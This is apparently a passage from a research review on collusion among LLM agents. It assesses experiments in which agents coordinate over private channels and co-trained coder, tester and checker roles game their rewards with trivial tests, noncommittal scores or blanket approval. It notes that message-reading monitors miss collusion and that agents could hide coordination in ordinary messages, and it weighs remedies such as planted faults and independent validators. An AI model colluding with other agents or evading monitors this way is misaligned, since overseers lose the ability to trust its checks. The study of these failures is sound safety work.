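The 11 models are weak evidence that agents collude unprompted, although the paper's abstract says most models show a propensity to do so. A model counts among the 11 if it showed any increase, however small, and if the private channel had no effect, 11 or more of the 19 models would still show an increase about a third of the time. On average, the channel raised the judge's score by 0.51 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval of −0.52 to 1.19 includes zero, so the channel may not have increased it.

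Some of the private messages were probably harmless. In one unprompted example of ordinary coordination, an agent claims a high-priority task that suits it and suggests that its partner choose a different one to avoid duplicate work. In a prompted example, by contrast, an agent proposes that it and its partner avoid the heavy work by steering the others towards it.

Nakamura and colleagues later ran GPT-4.1-mini with 50 random seeds instead of 10 and found an advantage of 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. They chose this model because its first results were high, and they call the finding exploratory.

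"Collusion on paper" describes agents that plan to collude but don't act on the plan. In the ticket task, two Kimi-K2 agents in a team of six planned together but gained no significant advantage, even when they could choose first. They didn't take the better choices available to them. In a hospital task, groups of department agents sometimes failed because they had little power over the outcome. Groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies succeeded much more reliably.

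Judge scores did not correlate significantly with coalition advantage across the models, so a monitor that reads only messages can raise false alarms and miss harmful behaviour. Agents might also hide their coordination in ordinary-looking messages.

### Agents trained together by weight updates

The models' weights stayed fixed in all of these experiments. Cahyono's agents learned from rewards in their context, and Nakamura and colleagues' agents followed prompts. Neither study shows what happens when training updates several agents on a joint reward. A habit learned through such training would be stored in an agent's weights, so wiping the agent's memory wouldn't remove it. A developer would have to train the habit away or return to an earlier checkpoint.

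The clearest case of agents learning to approve each other is the CoMAS variant whose agents ended up approving everything. But that variant directly rewarded critics for agreeing with each other, so it's unclear how easily the same thing would happen with a validator outside the group.

*$V_1$* (2026) trains one model both to write code and to score pairs of its own solutions. It reports that in simple versions of this training, the two roles "collude" to raise the reward without becoming more capable. The checker may give every solution a middling score, or the writer may produce empty solutions that the checker can easily identify as wrong.

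The remedy for middling scores is a reward that requires the checker to commit itself:

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}}\mathbf{1}\left[\,|v_i-y_i|\le 0.2\,\right]\left(1-|v_i-y_i|\right)$$

Here $v_i$ is the score for solution $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if it passes the known tests and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.5 earns nothing. To prevent empty solutions, the checker trains only on pairs with at least one correct solution.

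Neither failure is clearly collusion. A middling score doesn't involve the writer. Without the threshold, it would also get the checker less reward than a confident score, provided the checker had any useful information about whether the solution was correct. If a solution is 70% likely to be correct, a score of 1 gets an average reward of 0.7, while a score of 0.5 gets 0.5. Empty solutions make the checker's job easier, but the writer gets no reward for them, so any pressure to produce them would have to come through the shared weights. The main text doesn't report how often either failure occurred. With both remedies in place, the model wrote correct code 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more often than a model trained only to write code.

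Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, describe a similar danger when one model writes both code and tests. They argue that if the model can see the code first, it will write trivial tests that the code passes. They call this self-collusion but don't measure it. They instead reward one model for passing tests and a second model for writing tests that the first model's code fails. They use a known solution to each problem to filter out invalid tests, and also reward the second model for writing valid ones.

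A tester rewarded only for validity wrote trivial tests, which inflated the coder's rewards. The coder got credit for code that hadn't been properly tested, but this wasn't collusion, because the tester gained nothing from the coder's success. With opposed rewards, the smallest coder averaged 56.95% on three benchmarks, compared with 56.23% for a coder trained on human-written tests and 55.88% for a single model that wrote both code and tests but didn't look at the code when writing the tests. For the largest models, the gaps were only about 0.3 points.

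Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, keep both roles in one model and change how the tester earns its reward. A reward for the share of solutions that pass a test is highest for a test that accepts everything. They instead use mutual information, which measures how much the test's results reveal about which solutions are better according to known tests. They set the reward to zero if worse solutions tend to pass. With two right and two wrong solutions, the rewards are:

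| Generated test | Reward for the pass rate | Reward for information |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all four | 1 | 0 |
| Accepts only the right ones | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Accepts only the wrong ones | 0.5 | 0 |

With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score across five coding benchmarks rose from 30.2% to 35.9%. An earlier method that also trains one model as both coder and tester reached 34.5%, so the new reward and the other changes together added a modest amount at most. All three methods depend on known tests or solutions during training, so they don't show how to prevent collusion when no answer key exists, which is where a validator like MAPoRL's would be most useful.

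A more direct experiment would train two agents with separate weights to review each other's work, with individual reward in one run and shared reward in another. At each checkpoint, researchers could plant faulty work and measure how often the agents accept it, then repeat the test with an untrained partner. If only the shared-reward agents became lenient, and only towards each other, that would be good evidence that they had learned to collude because of the shared reward.

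### Which remedies help?

The best-supported remedy in Cahyono's experiments is to give agents rules they can follow. Repairing the channel worked immediately, and GPT-6-Luna agents also complied with a simpler rule that asked their partner to quote only the last line of the test output. In training, a system could automatically send reviewers complete logs and let them answer "cannot verify" without losing points. This would remove the incentive to break an impossible rule, but agents that gain by approving bad work would still approve it.

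Penalties have to be large if checks are rare. In the earlier example, approving a wrong piece of work gives the team a reward of 1. If an outside check catches a share $q$ of these approvals and subtracts a penalty $P$ for each one caught, approving wrong work still raises the team's expected reward as long as $qP < 1$. If the check catches 5% of them, the penalty has to exceed 20 to make approving wrong work a net loss.

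A second validator helps if its errors differ from those of the first. If each accepts 9% of wrong answers, a copied wrong answer passes both 0.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 9% of the time when they make the same errors. A stronger validator can also help, but it still makes errors. The strong grader that Mahmoud and colleagues used agreed with a panel of outside models 92% of the time before training, compared with 76–82% for the weak one. In the science domain, the panel still rejected 19–28% of the criteria that the strong grader newly credited during training.

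Publishing private messages can disrupt a coalition. When Nakamura and colleagues had a monitor post any private agreements about tasks on the public channel, the prompted coalition's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. But the monitor was told to flag all such agreements, whether or not they affected anyone else. The method would also expose harmless coordination, and it does nothing about agents that collude without discussing it. Relying on agents to report each other also seems unwise, because Avalon-M1's later checkpoints rarely alerted humans.

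Held-out checks can catch both shared error and collusion if the agents never train on them. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues compared the validator's scores on 1,000 training questions with GPT-4o's, and this showed them that the validator had failed. Agents that review each other can be tested in a similar way, by planting work with known faults. A few planted faults are enough to expose a pair that approves everything, but rare leniency is harder to find. Even if agents reject all of 45 planted faults, they could still be accepting about 6% of faulty work.
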